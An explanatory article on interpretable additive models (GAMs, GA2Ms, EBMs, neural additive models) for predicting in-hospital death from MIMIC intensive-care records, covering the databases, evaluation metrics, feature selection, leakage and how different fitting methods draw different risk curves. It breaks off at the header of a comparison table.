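# Interpretable additive models on intensive-care records

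## What an additive model is, and what the MIMIC records contain

Intensive-care units keep unusually detailed records of each patient, including vital signs about every hour, laboratory results, drugs, fluids and whether the patient left the hospital alive. Researchers most often use these records to estimate, from the first day or two of a stay, the probability that the patient will die in hospital. A generalized additive model (GAM) makes this estimate by adding up separate contributions from age, temperature, level of consciousness and other variables. Each contribution comes from a curve, and a doctor can inspect all the curves before anyone relies on the predictions.

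An open competition in 2012 set the task in roughly its current form. Scott, Lee and colleagues (2013) report in *Accessing the public MIMIC-II intensive care relational database for clinical research* that entrants received records of 12,000 stays of at least 48 hours, with up to 41 variables for each, and had to predict which patients died in hospital.

### The model as a sum

Probabilities do not add well, since a few bad signs together could push the total past 1. The model therefore adds on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of death. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has about −2.2, and 90% about +2.2. In full, the model is

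$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \cdots + f_D(x_D).$$

Each $x_i$ is a feature, a number computed from the record, such as mean heart rate over 24 hours. The constant $f_0$ is the same for everyone. Each $f_i$ is a shape function, the curve that turns one feature's value into a contribution (some clinical papers call it a risk function). Logistic regression, which is widely used in medical statistics, is the special case in which every shape function is a straight line. Nonlinear shape functions matter in intensive care because a temperature can be dangerous when it is either too low or too high. Several algorithms can fit them, using methods that range from smooth splines to boosted trees.

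The formula has a built-in restriction: a temperature of 35 °C contributes the same amount at age 30 as at age 85. Pairwise terms relax it. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, set the plain model beside the extended one, known as a GA2M, which on the log-odds scale reads

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = f_0 + \sum_{i} f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

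Each $f_{ij}$ is a surface over two features, usually drawn as a heat map. Radenovic and colleagues concede that using these surfaces sacrifices some readability for accuracy. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly with the number of features, reaching 561 for 34 features.

A worked example shows the arithmetic. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, fitted a GA2M to the first 48 hours of stays in MIMIC-III, one of the databases described below. Its constant was −2.48, which corresponds to a 7.7% probability of death. Now take a patient whose age contributes +0.6, whose score on the Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS, a measure of consciousness from 3, deep coma, to 15, fully awake) contributes +0.9, and whose temperature contributes −0.2. These three contributions are invented for the illustration,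 and every other term is set at zero. The sum is

$$-2.48 + 0.6 + 0.9 - 0.2 = -1.18, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.18}} \approx 23.5\%.$$

Adding on the log-odds scale means multiplying the odds, so +0.9 makes any patient's odds of death about 2.5 times as large. The change in percentage points depends on the starting risk. On its own, +0.9 would raise a risk of 7.7% to 17%, and a risk of 50% to 71%. The original study's questionnaire for doctors labels the vertical axis "log10-odds", but −2.48 corresponds to 7.7% only with the natural logarithm; base 10 would give 0.3%.

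The formula does not fix the height of each curve. Adding 1 to every point of the age curve and subtracting 1 from the constant $f_0$ leaves every patient's prediction unchanged. The usual solution is to centre each curve by shifting it until its average over the training patients is zero, then adjust $f_0$ to compensate. A height of zero on the age curve then means an average contribution, and +0.6 means 0.6 more than average. The constant becomes the average log-odds, but converting that average to a probability does not generally give the death rate. For example, two patients with risks of 1% and 30% have an average risk of 15.5%, but their average log-odds correspond to a risk of only 6%.

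Pairwise terms need a stricter version of the same correction, because a heat map of age against a blood test can contain a piece that depends on the blood test alone. Moving that piece into the blood test's own curve would not change the predictions. Purification moves all such pieces into the single curves, until each row and column of the heat map averages zero. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) tests this procedure on MIMIC-III. The GA2M's age curve hardly changed. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, changed a good deal, even though the algorithm had fitted the pairwise terms only to what the single curves left unexplained. A doctor who looked only at the urea curve before purification would therefore have missed part of urea's effect on the model's predictions.

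With the terms fixed in this way, the plots are "an exact description of how GAMs compute a prediction", as Radenovic and colleagues put it. To score a patient, the computer reads the value of each curve and heat map for that patient and adds them up. Someone with the printed plots and a calculator would get the same answer, up to the precision with which they could read the plots.

The curves are exact only as a description of how the model computes risk. A falling curve means that the model gives lower risk to patients with higher values, not that raising the value would help anyone. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) points out that when features are correlated, there is no uniquely right way to divide a prediction among the curves. Hegselmann and colleagues ran into this problem with the GCS. Their model had one curve for the total score and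 others for the component scores that make up the total, so several curves contributed to a comatose patient's predicted risk, and nobody could judge one of them without the others.

### The MIMIC databases

Most of the models in this literature were trained on records from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintains these records, with identifying details removed, in successive versions of a database called MIMIC, now short for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care.

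| Database | Admissions | Intensive-care stays | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II (version 2.6) | 2001–2008 | 40,426 | 32,536, newborns included |
| MIMIC-III | 2001–2012 | 53,423 (adults) | 38,597 (adults) |
| MIMIC-IV (version 3.1) | 2008–2022 | 94,458 | 65,366 |

The MIMIC-II counts, which include over 7,000 newborns, come from PhysioNet, the online archive that distributes all three databases. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) gives the MIMIC-III figures, and *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) gives those for the current release. MIMIC-III extends MIMIC-II, and MIMIC-IV includes the years 2008 to 2012, which MIMIC-III also covers. Training a model on one version and testing it on the next is therefore a weaker check than it sounds unless the researchers separate the periods.

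A MIMIC-III hospital admission has an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements. Nurses verified vital signs about once an hour. The database also includes drugs, fluids in and out, procedures such as dialysis, free-text notes, billing codes and dates of death. The median adult patient was 65.8 years old, and 11.5% of adult hospital admissions ended in death, ranging from 4.6% for patients who first went to cardiac surgery recovery to 14.5% for those in the medical unit. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar proportion, with in-hospital death for 11.6% of the 73,181 intensive-care stays in an earlier release of MIMIC-IV.

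The median adult stay in MIMIC-III lasted 2.1 days, so a model that needs a full 48 hours of data must exclude nearly half of all stays, including those of the patients who died soonest. This helps explain why the MIMIC-III benchmark that Hegselmann and colleagues used contained only 21,139 stays. Requiring only 24 hours of data excludes less than a quarter of stays.

The curators deliberately released these records uncleaned so that they would resemble the data hospitals store. Errors in the records can distort the plots that make up an additive model, and Hegselmann and colleagues deleted 157 implausible measurements that would have stretched the axes of their curves. To protect the privacy of patients over 89, the curators of MIMIC-III shifted their birth dates so that they appear to be more than 300 years old. An age curve fitted to the raw column would extend to 300 years. MIMIC-IV lists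 the same group's age as 91.

Access to MIMIC is free, but researchers must apply through PhysioNet, complete a course on research with human data, and sign an agreement, which for MIMIC-III forbids any attempt to identify patients. This open access is a major reason so many studies use the same Boston patients, and it lets later teams rerun earlier work.

### Scoring predictions when one patient in ten dies

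When about 10% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is right 90% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure and studies report others. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, Karim, Kim and Jeong (2026) used vital signs from the first 24 hours to predict death in hospital for 51,598 first intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-IV. Of these admissions, 5,339 (10.3%) ended in death in hospital. Their best model was XGBoost, a large ensemble of boosted decision trees.

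Its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, was 0.803. This means that in about 80% of random pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the model gives the higher risk to the patient who died. Random guessing would do so in 50% of pairs. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. If every log-odds in the worked example's model were doubled, its AUROC would not change, but the predicted risk for the patient at 23.5% would fall to 8.6%.

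The mix of patients in a sample also affects a model's AUROC. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe an example from fertility medicine in which a sample with many obvious cases inflated the AUROC. An intensive-care sample with many routine heart-surgery patients could plausibly do the same for a mortality model.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a model identifies the patients who die. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of deaths that the model flags. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises recall but usually lowers precision, and AUPRC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. Random guessing would score the death rate, here 0.103, and XGBoost scored 0.341. If a third of the patients died, an AUPRC of 0.34 would be barely better than chance, so comparing AUPRC between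 studies with different death rates can be misleading.

Results at a single threshold can look much worse than either area. When Karim and colleagues flagged everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, recall was 0.091 and specificity, the share of survivors left unflagged, was 0.990. Of 1,000 such patients, about 103 die. The model would flag around nine of them, along with about nine survivors, and miss the other 94. Few patients have a risk above 50% when the average is about 10%, so the default threshold is a bad choice for this task. Lowering it catches more deaths but also causes more false alarms.

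A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed death rates. Among patients given a risk of about 20%, for example, about 20 in 100 would die. The 23.5% in the worked example is only worth reporting if the model is well calibrated, which neither AUROC nor AUPRC measures. Researchers usually check calibration by plotting predicted against observed death rates. Many also report the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), which reflects both calibration and ranking. XGBoost scored 0.080. Giving every patient the same 10.3% risk would score 0.093, so the improvement is real but smaller than an AUROC of 0.8 might suggest.

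### Readable models and explanations made afterwards

Karim and colleagues' paper has "interpretable" in its title, but the model it interprets is XGBoost, a large boosted-tree ensemble that nobody can read as a whole. They explained it after training with SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which gives each variable a share of one patient's prediction. Many other 2026 papers with "interpretable" in the title do the same. Karim and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, which a person can read directly, but they applied SHAP to XGBoost because it performed best.

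The two approaches are easy to confuse because SHAP also produces a sum, with shares that add up to the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction. In a plain additive model, a GCS of 7 contributes the same amount for every patient, and that amount can be read from the curve in advance, but in a tree ensemble the SHAP share for a GCS of 7 can change with the patient's other values. The shares for many patients then form a cloud of points when plotted, which is not enough to compute the next patient's risk. An explanation made afterwards approximates the model in this sense.

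Rudin and colleagues argue that high-stakes decisions should not rest on such explanations, because an explanation can misdescribe the model and give it undeserved authority. Their example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica journalists built an approximation of COMPAS in which race mattered, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues call that inference faulty, but add that the score's real dependence on race remains unclear. The example applies only partly to SHAP, which works on the actual model rather than an approximation.

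Karim and colleagues take the other side, regarding SHAP as "a principled means of quantifying feature contributions", both for a whole cohort and for one patient. They think that pairing it with a strong predictor can make the output understandable to clinicians. SHAP also lets developers choose whichever model predicts best. It may well be enough for telling a doctor which vital signs raised tonight's score, although Karim and colleagues want prospective clinical evaluation before routine use.

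The case for readable models looks stronger when the aim is to check a model before it is used on a ward. Hegselmann and colleagues argue that clinicians often have no time to verify an explanation for each prediction, but could review a transparent model once and then use its output. This only works if the model is small enough to review. Their version with all 714 features and some 254,000 possible pairs fitted the GA2M formula, but no doctor could have reviewed it all. They cut it to 34 curves and 34 heat maps.

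## Which clinical variables go into the models

The 34 curves in that smaller model come from only 17 clinical variables. Hegselmann and colleagues took these variables from an existing benchmark, a fixed dataset and prediction task on which different teams can compare their models. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues built it from MIMIC-III and described it in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (2017). They published the code, so anyone with access to the database can recreate the benchmark.

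### The 17 variables of the MIMIC-III benchmark

The models use 17 clinical variables, a subset of those in the 2012 competition. *Exploratory Analysis of Federated Learning Methods with Differential Privacy on MIMIC-III* (Horvath, Berchier and colleagues, 2023) lists them all.

| Variable | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Heart rate | Heartbeats per minute |
| Systolic blood pressure | Peak pressure in the arteries as the heart contracts |
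| Diastolic blood pressure | Lowest pressure between beats |
| Mean blood pressure | Average pressure over the whole heartbeat |
| Respiratory rate | Breaths per minute |
| Oxygen saturation | Share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen |
| Fraction of inspired oxygen | Share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes in: 21% for room air, more with a mask or ventilator |
| Temperature | Body temperature |
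| Capillary refill rate | How fast colour returns to skin after pressing it, a rough sign of circulation |
| Glucose | Blood sugar |
| pH | Acidity of the blood |
| GCS, eye opening | What it takes to make the patient open their eyes |
| GCS, verbal response | How coherently the patient speaks |
| GCS, motor response | How the patient moves on command or in response to pain |
| GCS, total | Sum of the three GCS components |
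| Height | Body height |
| Weight | Body weight |

Some of these variables overlap. The GCS total is the sum of its three components, and mean blood pressure is roughly a weighted average of systolic and diastolic pressure, so the list contains fewer than 17 independent measurements.

More surprisingly, the list omits age and both standard blood tests of kidney function, urea and creatinine. A model built on these 17 variables has no age curve, so both the age contribution in the earlier worked example and its size were invented.

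### From hourly readings to a row of numbers

An additive model needs the same set of inputs for every patient, but an intensive-care record is a long series of readings taken at irregular times. Harutyunyan and colleagues started with more than 250 million recorded events. They discarded events they could not reliably match to a stay, kept only the listed variables, and ended with about 31 million events.

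For the simpler models they then computed six statistics per variable: minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew (how lopsided the readings are) and the number of measurements. They did this over seven windows, namely the whole record, its first 10%, 25% and 50%, and its last 10%, 25% and 50%. In a 48-hour record the shorter windows last 4.8, 12 and 24 hours. Each variable yields 42 features, and the total is

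$$17 \times 7 \times 6 = 714.$$

The windows matter because the six statistics ignore the order of the readings. Suppose a patient's heart rate reads 80, 90, 100 and then 130. The mean is 100, the standard deviation about 19, the minimum 80 and the maximum 130. A patient with the same readings in reverse order would get identical statistics, although the first patient is getting worse and the second may be settling. Comparing an early window with a late one shows whether the heart rate rose or fell.

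Hegselmann and colleagues dropped that distinction. After discussions with clinicians, they kept only the mean and standard deviation over 48 hours, which gives 17 × 2 = 34 features. The AUROC of their GA2M fell from 0.872 with 714 features to 0.851 with 34, and its AUPRC fell from 0.533 to 0.465. The test set had only 3,236 stays, and the 95% intervals for the two AUROCs overlap. Logistic regression's AUROC fell further, from 0.848 to 0.794. One likely reason is that logistic regression needs separate linear terms for the minimum and maximum temperature to penalise both fever and low temperature, and the shorter list includes neither.

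Another way to keep the direction of change is to include a slope. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) modelled whether patients leaving intensive care at University Hospital Münster in Germany would return or die within three days. It summarised each series by its median, interquartile range, minimum, maximum and linear trend over three windows counted back from discharge. The windows were 4, 12 and 24 hours for frequently measured variables, and 1, 3 and 7 days for rarely measured ones. This gave 15 features per series, and 1,423 features in total from the study's 169 variables.

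### How the lists compare

Doctors chose variables for severity scores such as SAPS II and APACHE II long before MIMIC existed. These scores assign points to the worst value of each measurement in the first 24 hours, and their designers kept the lists short so that staff could work out the score by hand. Purushotham, Meng and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets*, rebuilt the SAPS II inputs from MIMIC-III. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, made their own list because they needed variables that both MIMIC-IV and a university hospital in Dresden record.

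| Selection | Variables | Contents | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III benchmark | 17 | Vital signs, GCS, glucose, pH, height, weight | First 48 hours |
| SAPS II | 17 | 12 physiological measurements, age, type of admission, AIDS, blood cancer, metastatic cancer | First 24 hours |
| APACHE II | 14 | 12 physiological measurements, age, chronic ill health | First 24 hours |
| Dresden study | 28 | Age, gender, weight, vital signs, GCS, oxygen and ventilation measures, 17 or so blood tests | First 24 hours for death and length of stay, last 24 for readmission |
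| Münster readmission study | 169 | 120 measurements and other items, 49 medication variables | Up to 7 days before discharge |

GCS, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and some measure of oxygenation appear in all five selections in the table. Age is missing only from the benchmark, and respiratory rate only from SAPS II. The selections use different measures of kidney function. SAPS II uses urea and urine output, APACHE II uses creatinine, and the Dresden list has both urea and creatinine. The Münster model used urea and an estimated filtration rate, which laboratories calculate from creatinine. Sodium, potassium and the white blood cell count are in every list except the benchmark's, so readers can learn little from a model trained on the benchmark about the blood tests that intensive-care doctors order every day.

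The number of variables depends on how a variable is defined. Purushotham and colleagues combined 26 item codes for different catheters and drainage routes into the single SAPS II input "urine output". In Münster, the hospital's system held 6,496 item definitions. The team reduced these to 169 variables by dropping billing and device entries, merging duplicates, and grouping drugs into 49 categories with advice from a senior physician.

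### Choices behind the lists

The observation window determines what a feature means and which patients the model covers. Harutyunyan and colleagues chose 48 hours, longer than usual, so that a model could pick up changes in a patient's condition. This excludes shorter stays, and the death rate among the remaining patients is 13.2%. Averaging over a longer window also obscures brief events. Twenty minutes of dangerously low blood pressure will hardly change a 48-hour mean but will show up in the minimum, which is a good argument for the older scores' rule of using the worst value.

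The next step is cleaning the data, which includes reconciling units. Purushotham and colleagues built their temperature input from four item codes, two in Fahrenheit and two in Celsius. A normal reading of 98.6 °F left unconverted in a Celsius column would extend the temperature curve far beyond what a living patient could have. When at least 90% of a variable's records shared one unit, the team kept those records and dropped the rest. Otherwise, they converted the units, or dropped the variable if they found no conversion rule.

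Their summary of patient characteristics still contains a mistake. It gives a median "urea" of 1,577 mmol/l, which is impossible in blood. The figure is almost certainly mislabelled urine output in millilitres, since it is lower in patients who died, and kidney failure would raise urea. A doctor would spot the error at once on the axis of a curve but might never notice it in an opaque model.

Whether to include treatments is harder to decide. A drug or ventilator setting reflects what the staff thought of the patient, so including it can improve prediction, but it also ties the model to one hospital's habits. Bohlen and colleagues left out medications, treatment choices and reasons for admission because they expected these to vary between hospitals. The Münster team included treatments, and its selection procedure kept features such as the time since the patient last had a breathing tube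 and whether staff had given drugs for constipation.

Even the Dresden list includes variables that reflect treatment. Staff set the fraction of inspired oxygen, and sedation lowers the GCS. The benchmark's sixth statistic, the number of measurements, also reflects care, since a patient with many blood gas measurements is often one the staff were worried about. Drug records have a further problem because the MIMIC-III prescriptions table lists medicines that doctors ordered, which patients did not necessarily receive.

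A feature leaks the outcome if it contains information that would not be available at the time of prediction. In MIMIC-III, leaks usually come from diagnosis codes. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that these codes have no timestamps and apply to the whole hospital visit, so they don't show when a doctor made the diagnosis. Purushotham and colleagues nevertheless had to use them for the three chronic diseases in SAPS II. This probably does little harm for metastatic cancer, which usually predates the admission. A code for cardiac arrest would be much worse, because it may record the death that the model is supposed to predict.

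The same feature, such as length of stay, can be legitimate in one task and a leak in another. Bohlen and colleagues included length of stay in their readmission model because staff know it at discharge. In a model that predicts death after 24 hours, it would leak information that is not yet available when the prediction is made.

Leakage can also occur when the same patient appears in both the training and test data. A model trained on a patient's first stay and tested on the second can score higher than it would on a new patient. Purushotham and colleagues prevented this by using only first admissions. Harutyunyan and colleagues kept later stays, but put all the stays of 15% of patients in the test set.

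### Cutting 465 features to 14

A 2024 experiment on 35,128 MIMIC-III patients measured how much prediction depends on a long feature list. The researchers adapted the benchmark to the first 24 hours, replaced the GCS components with the total score, and dropped features with more than half their values missing. These changes left 11 of the 17 variables. Calculating 42 statistics for each variable and adding age, gender and ethnicity produced 465 features.

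They then cut the list to 14 in two ways, keeping age, gender and ethnicity both times. They made one selection by hand, choosing the 24-hour mean of each of the 11 variables. They made the other automatically with sequential floating selection, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves a logistic regression in cross-validation (repeated training on four fifths of the patients and testing on the rest). After each addition, it also drops any features whose removal improves the model, since a feature that was useful early on can become redundant. For instance, the whole-day GCS may add little once the model has the GCS from the last few hours.

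Cutting the features to 14 lowered the AUROC for predicting death by 0.014 to 0.027 in the additive and opaque models. The loss was generally smaller when the features were selected automatically. The choice of features usually mattered more than whether the model was additive or opaque.

A few features evidently account for most of the predictive power. With only the first feature chosen by the automatic procedure, logistic regression reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.75, depending on whether it was predicting death, a stay of over three days or a stay of over seven days. For each task, some small subset even outperformed the full set of 462 features without age, gender and ethnicity. This comparison may slightly overstate the small subsets' performance, since the procedure chose them by their cross-validation scores. It still suggests that many of the 42 statistics per variable are redundant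 or noise, at least for a linear model.

When variables are selected with logistic regression, one that is dangerous at both extremes might be discarded, because a straight-line fit can show little effect even where an additive model could fit a useful curve. This did not happen with temperature, which the automatic procedure kept when predicting death.

However, the automatic list was harder to read. It included the GCS over the final 144 minutes of the day, which is easy enough to understand, but also the standard deviation of the GCS over the first 12 hours, which some of the doctors consulted did not want in a model. Someone building a model for doctors to review might reasonably accept a slightly lower AUROC to use 11 plain averages instead.

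### Leaving out age, gender and ethnicity

The same researchers also trained models on the 11 clinical features alone. Performance held up fairly well for predicting length of stay but dropped noticeably for predicting death. The experiment removed age, gender and ethnicity together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

Among age, sex and ethnicity, age is the obvious candidate for predicting mortality. SAPS II and APACHE II both give points for age but not for sex or ethnicity. In the similar MIMIC-III cohort of Purushotham and colleagues, the median age was 73.9 among patients who died and 65.0 among survivors. Sex differed much less between the two groups, with women making up 46.3% of those who died and 42.9% of survivors. Grouping age with ethnicity as "sensitive" may make legal sense, but readers could easily mistake the result for evidence that a mortality model needs ethnicity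 as an input.

The gender result also shows how much a variable's contribution depends on the others in the model. The figures from Purushotham and colleagues imply that 11.2% of women and 9.9% of men died. Yet with the other 13 features included, every additive model in the 2024 experiment assigned the higher risk to men. This could happen if, for example, the women were older on average.

Deleting a variable does not necessarily delete its influence. *InstaSHAP* (2025), which studies the mathematical link between additive models and SHAP, works through a small case that shows why. Let the outcome be $x + xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$. If a model sees only $y$, the best curve it can learn is

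$$f(y) = \rho y + \rho y^2.$$

When $\rho$ is zero, the curve is flat because $y$ alone predicts nothing. As the correlation grows, the curve becomes less flat because $y$ increasingly stands in for the missing $x$. In an intensive-care model, $x$ might be age and $y$ urea, which tends to rise as kidneys age. If the model left out age, the urea curve would probably become steeper, and a doctor would see an effect of age labelled as an effect of urea.

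The final Münster model does not include sex, the place a patient was admitted from or the use of drugs to raise blood pressure, although all three were available. The Münster team suggests that some of this information may have been carried by other variables, such as blood loss, which usually indicates recent surgery.

In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, removing age, gender and ethnicity caused no visible change in the remaining curves. The drop in AUROC fits with this, because the models would have lost little if the other 11 features had been good substitutes for age. Those features were mostly vital signs and did not include urea or creatinine. A list with more blood tests and chronic diseases would offer more substitutes, so the loss in AUROC would probably be smaller and the hidden influence larger.

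The main argument for keeping a sensitive variable such as ethnicity in an additive model during development is that its curve shows how much it changes the predicted risk. Reviewers can then decide whether that change is medically justified. Using ethnicity to set a patient's risk may still be unacceptable, whatever the curve looks like. But a team that removes it at the start loses the most direct way to see its effect, and still has to check whether the predictions differ between groups.

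## How the curves are fitted, and whether different methods draw the same curve

Once a team has settled on its features, an algorithm has to draw a curve for each one. The common methods all look for curves that give high predicted risks to patients who died and low ones to patients who survived. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death in hospital, they usually measure failure with the log loss,

$$L = -\sum_{\text{patients}} \left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right],$$

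where $y$ is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for a survivor, and $p$ is the predicted probability of death. Minimising $L$ alone would give useless curves. A curve free to take any shape could shoot up at the exact mean heart rate of each patient who died and drop at that of each survivor, and it would say nothing about the next patient. Every method therefore restricts the curves, and the restrictions differ.

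### Penalised splines

The oldest approach uses splines, which are chains of short cubic polynomials that join without a visible corner. The joins are called knots. The software writes each curve as a weighted sum of fixed, bump-shaped functions $B_j$,

$$f_i(x_i) = \sum_j \beta_{ij} B_j(x_i),$$

so it only has to find the weights $\beta_{ij}$. To keep the curve from wiggling after individual patients, it minimises the log loss plus a penalty for bending:

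$$L + \sum_i \lambda_i \int f_i''(x)^2\,dx.$$

The second derivative $f_i''$ measures how sharply the curve bends at each point. A very large $\lambda_i$ makes the curve a straight line, as in logistic regression, while a $\lambda_i of zero lets it follow the noise. The software usually chooses $\lambda_i$ by estimating how well each value would predict patients left out of the fit.

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared splines with other ways of fitting additive models on ten datasets, including MIMIC-II and MIMIC-III. They allowed each spline up to 50 knots, and found that more knots made fitting unworkable on large datasets. Because the splines are penalized for bending, they tend to round off sudden steps in risk.

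### The explainable boosting machine

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds each curve as a series of flat steps. It first sorts the values of each variable into bins, usually a few hundred at most, and gives every patient the same starting risk. Then it takes one variable and fits a small decision tree to the residuals, the differences between the actual outcomes and the model's predictions.

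Suppose, as an invented example, that the starting risk is 10% and the first tree splits age at 70, with death rates of 14% among the older patients and 7% among the younger ones. Raising the older group's predicted risk from 10% to 14% would mean adding about 0.38 to its log-odds. The algorithm adds only a small fraction of that, set by the learning rate. With the rate of 0.01 that Chang and colleagues used, the age curve rises by about 0.004 above 70 and falls by about as much below it.

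The algorithm then recalculates the residuals and moves to the next variable. After the last variable it returns to age, and it keeps cycling until predictions for held-out patients stop improving, which can take thousands of rounds. Each tree uses a single variable, so the age trees add up to one step function with a fixed height for each bin. A single run also picks up noise from its sample, so the EBM repeats the process on resampled versions of the training data and averages the curves. Chang and colleagues used 100 resamplings.

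The algorithm fits pairwise terms last, holding the finished curves fixed. For each pair of variables, it tries one cut on each variable, which divides the patients into four groups, and measures how much of the error left by the curves the four group averages would remove. It ranks the pairs by this measure, keeps as many as the user asks for, and fits a surface to each in small steps, as it did for the curves. The ranking is crude because there are so many pairs to test, and it can miss an interaction that a single cut on each variable does not reveal.

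### Neural networks, one variable at a time

A neural additive model gives each variable its own small neural network, which takes in one number and puts out one contribution to the prediction. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) used networks with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. Training adds up the outputs, compares the resulting prediction with the outcome, and uses the error to adjust all the networks at once rather than one at a time. Plotting each network's output over the range of its variable gives the exact shape function, so nobody needs to look inside the networks.

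Ordinary networks have a bias towards smooth curves. Agarwal and colleagues showed this with 100 evenly spaced values, each with its own random probability of a positive outcome. A standard network had enough capacity to reproduce the jagged pattern but drew a fairly smooth line through it. They therefore designed a hidden unit that computes

$$h(x) = \sigma\!\left(e^{w}(x-b)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Because the weight $w$ sits in an exponent, a modest change in it makes the slope very steep, and the curve can jump.

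On MIMIC-II, networks with these units drew visibly jumpier curves than standard ones, and both versions had an AUC of about 0.829. This is almost certainly an AUROC, although Agarwal and colleagues describe it as the area under the precision-recall curve. A precision-recall area that high would be extraordinary for predicting death in intensive care, and 0.829 is close to the AUROC of 0.834 that Chang and colleagues report for an EBM on MIMIC-II.

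IGANN (short for interpretable generalized additive neural network) combines networks with boosting. Each of its networks has one hidden layer, and the curve for variable $i$ has the form

$$f_i(x_i) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\sigma(a_{ij}x_i + b_{ij}) + \text{constant}.$$

The algorithm draws the inner weights $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ at random and never changes them. Only the outer weights $w_{ij}$ need fitting, which is about as easy as fitting a linear regression. The algorithm fits each new small network to the residuals of the ones before it, as an EBM does with its trees, but the resulting curves are much smoother.

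### Smoothed bins and time to death

*DNAMite* (Van Ness, Block and Udell, 2024) combines bins with neural networks. It assigns a list of learned numbers to each bin, and feeds the variable's network a weighted average of the lists for the patient's bin and its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve, shrinking with distance from the patient's bin. A wider bell gives a smoother shape function, so the user can set the smoothness directly.

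DNAMite is designed for survival analysis, which predicts when an event will happen as well as whether it will. The model estimates the probability of death by each of several chosen times, and every variable has a separate curve for each time. Some patients' records end before anyone knows when they died, a problem called censoring. To account for this, DNAMite's training gives extra weight to patients who remain under observation, so that they also represent those who have dropped out.

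*dnamite* (Van Ness and Udell, 2025) released the method as a software package and demonstrated it on 36,639 MIMIC-III patients. The most important variable for death within seven days was code status, which records how much staff should do in an emergency. It partly reflects a judgement that the patient is dying. Variation in red blood cell size mattered relatively more for death within a year. The curves had much the same shape at different times but different heights.

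The absolute risks from this demonstration are doubtful. Patients with no recorded death drop out of the data at their last discharge, whereas those who died after going home stay in until they die. Dropping out early is therefore a sign of survival, but the default weighting treats it as unrelated to risk, so the predicted one-year death rates are probably too high. Van Ness and Udell's calibration plots would not reveal the problem, because their estimates of the observed rates rely on the same assumption.

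### Equal accuracy, different curves

The 2024 MIMIC-III experiment from the previous section fitted three of these methods to the same 14 features. The EBM's age curve was jagged, with abrupt steps. The spline had fewer but larger waves, and IGANN drew a smooth line. All three showed the risk of death rising almost steadily with age. The curves for a stay of more than three days rose with age and then fell sharply after 80, a reversal that logistic regression cannot represent. But someone checking whether the risk of death jumps at a particular age would get a different answer from each plot. Doctors also differ on whether smooth or stepped curves are easier to use.

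Two programs that fit the same type of curve can produce different shapes, so the software's settings evidently matter too. Van Ness and Udell plotted age curves from four packages. Their own package, the EBM and the spline package mgcv gave similar shapes. PyGAM, which also fits splines, produced an age curve that they call completely uninterpretable, although its AUROC was only marginally lower. Chang and colleagues had chosen PyGAM for its mix of accuracy, robustness and speed, after finding mgcv unstable on two of their non-MIMIC datasets.

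Chang and colleagues compared fitting methods most thoroughly. Besides EBMs and splines, they tested XGBoost limited to trees with a single split, which makes it an additive model, and the fused lasso, which penalises every change in height between neighbouring values and so favours flat stretches. On MIMIC-III the four methods had AUROCs between 0.812 and 0.815, and repeated runs of a single method varied by more than that. The curves still differed. On MIMIC-II, the risk curves from the two tree methods dipped near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, while those from the spline and the fused lasso did not. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to doctors treating patients above those thresholds more aggressively.

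Nobody knows the true curves behind real data, so Chang and colleagues made datasets with known curves to test which plots were right. They kept the real patients' features, fitted an additive model, and used its predictions to generate new outcomes, so that model's curves were the true ones for the new data. They repeated this with five kinds of model, refitted every method to each new dataset, and measured the average distance between the recovered and true curves.

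Each method did best when the true curves came from a model of its own kind. Because real curves could be of any kind, Chang and colleagues scored each method by its worst result across the five sources of true curves. The method closest to the truth scores 100 and the furthest scores 0, so a score shows how a method compares with the others, not what share of the curve it got right.

| Method | AUROC, MIMIC-II | AUROC, MIMIC-III | Worst-case recovery, MIMIC-II | Worst-case recovery, MIMIC-III |
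|---|---|---|---|---|
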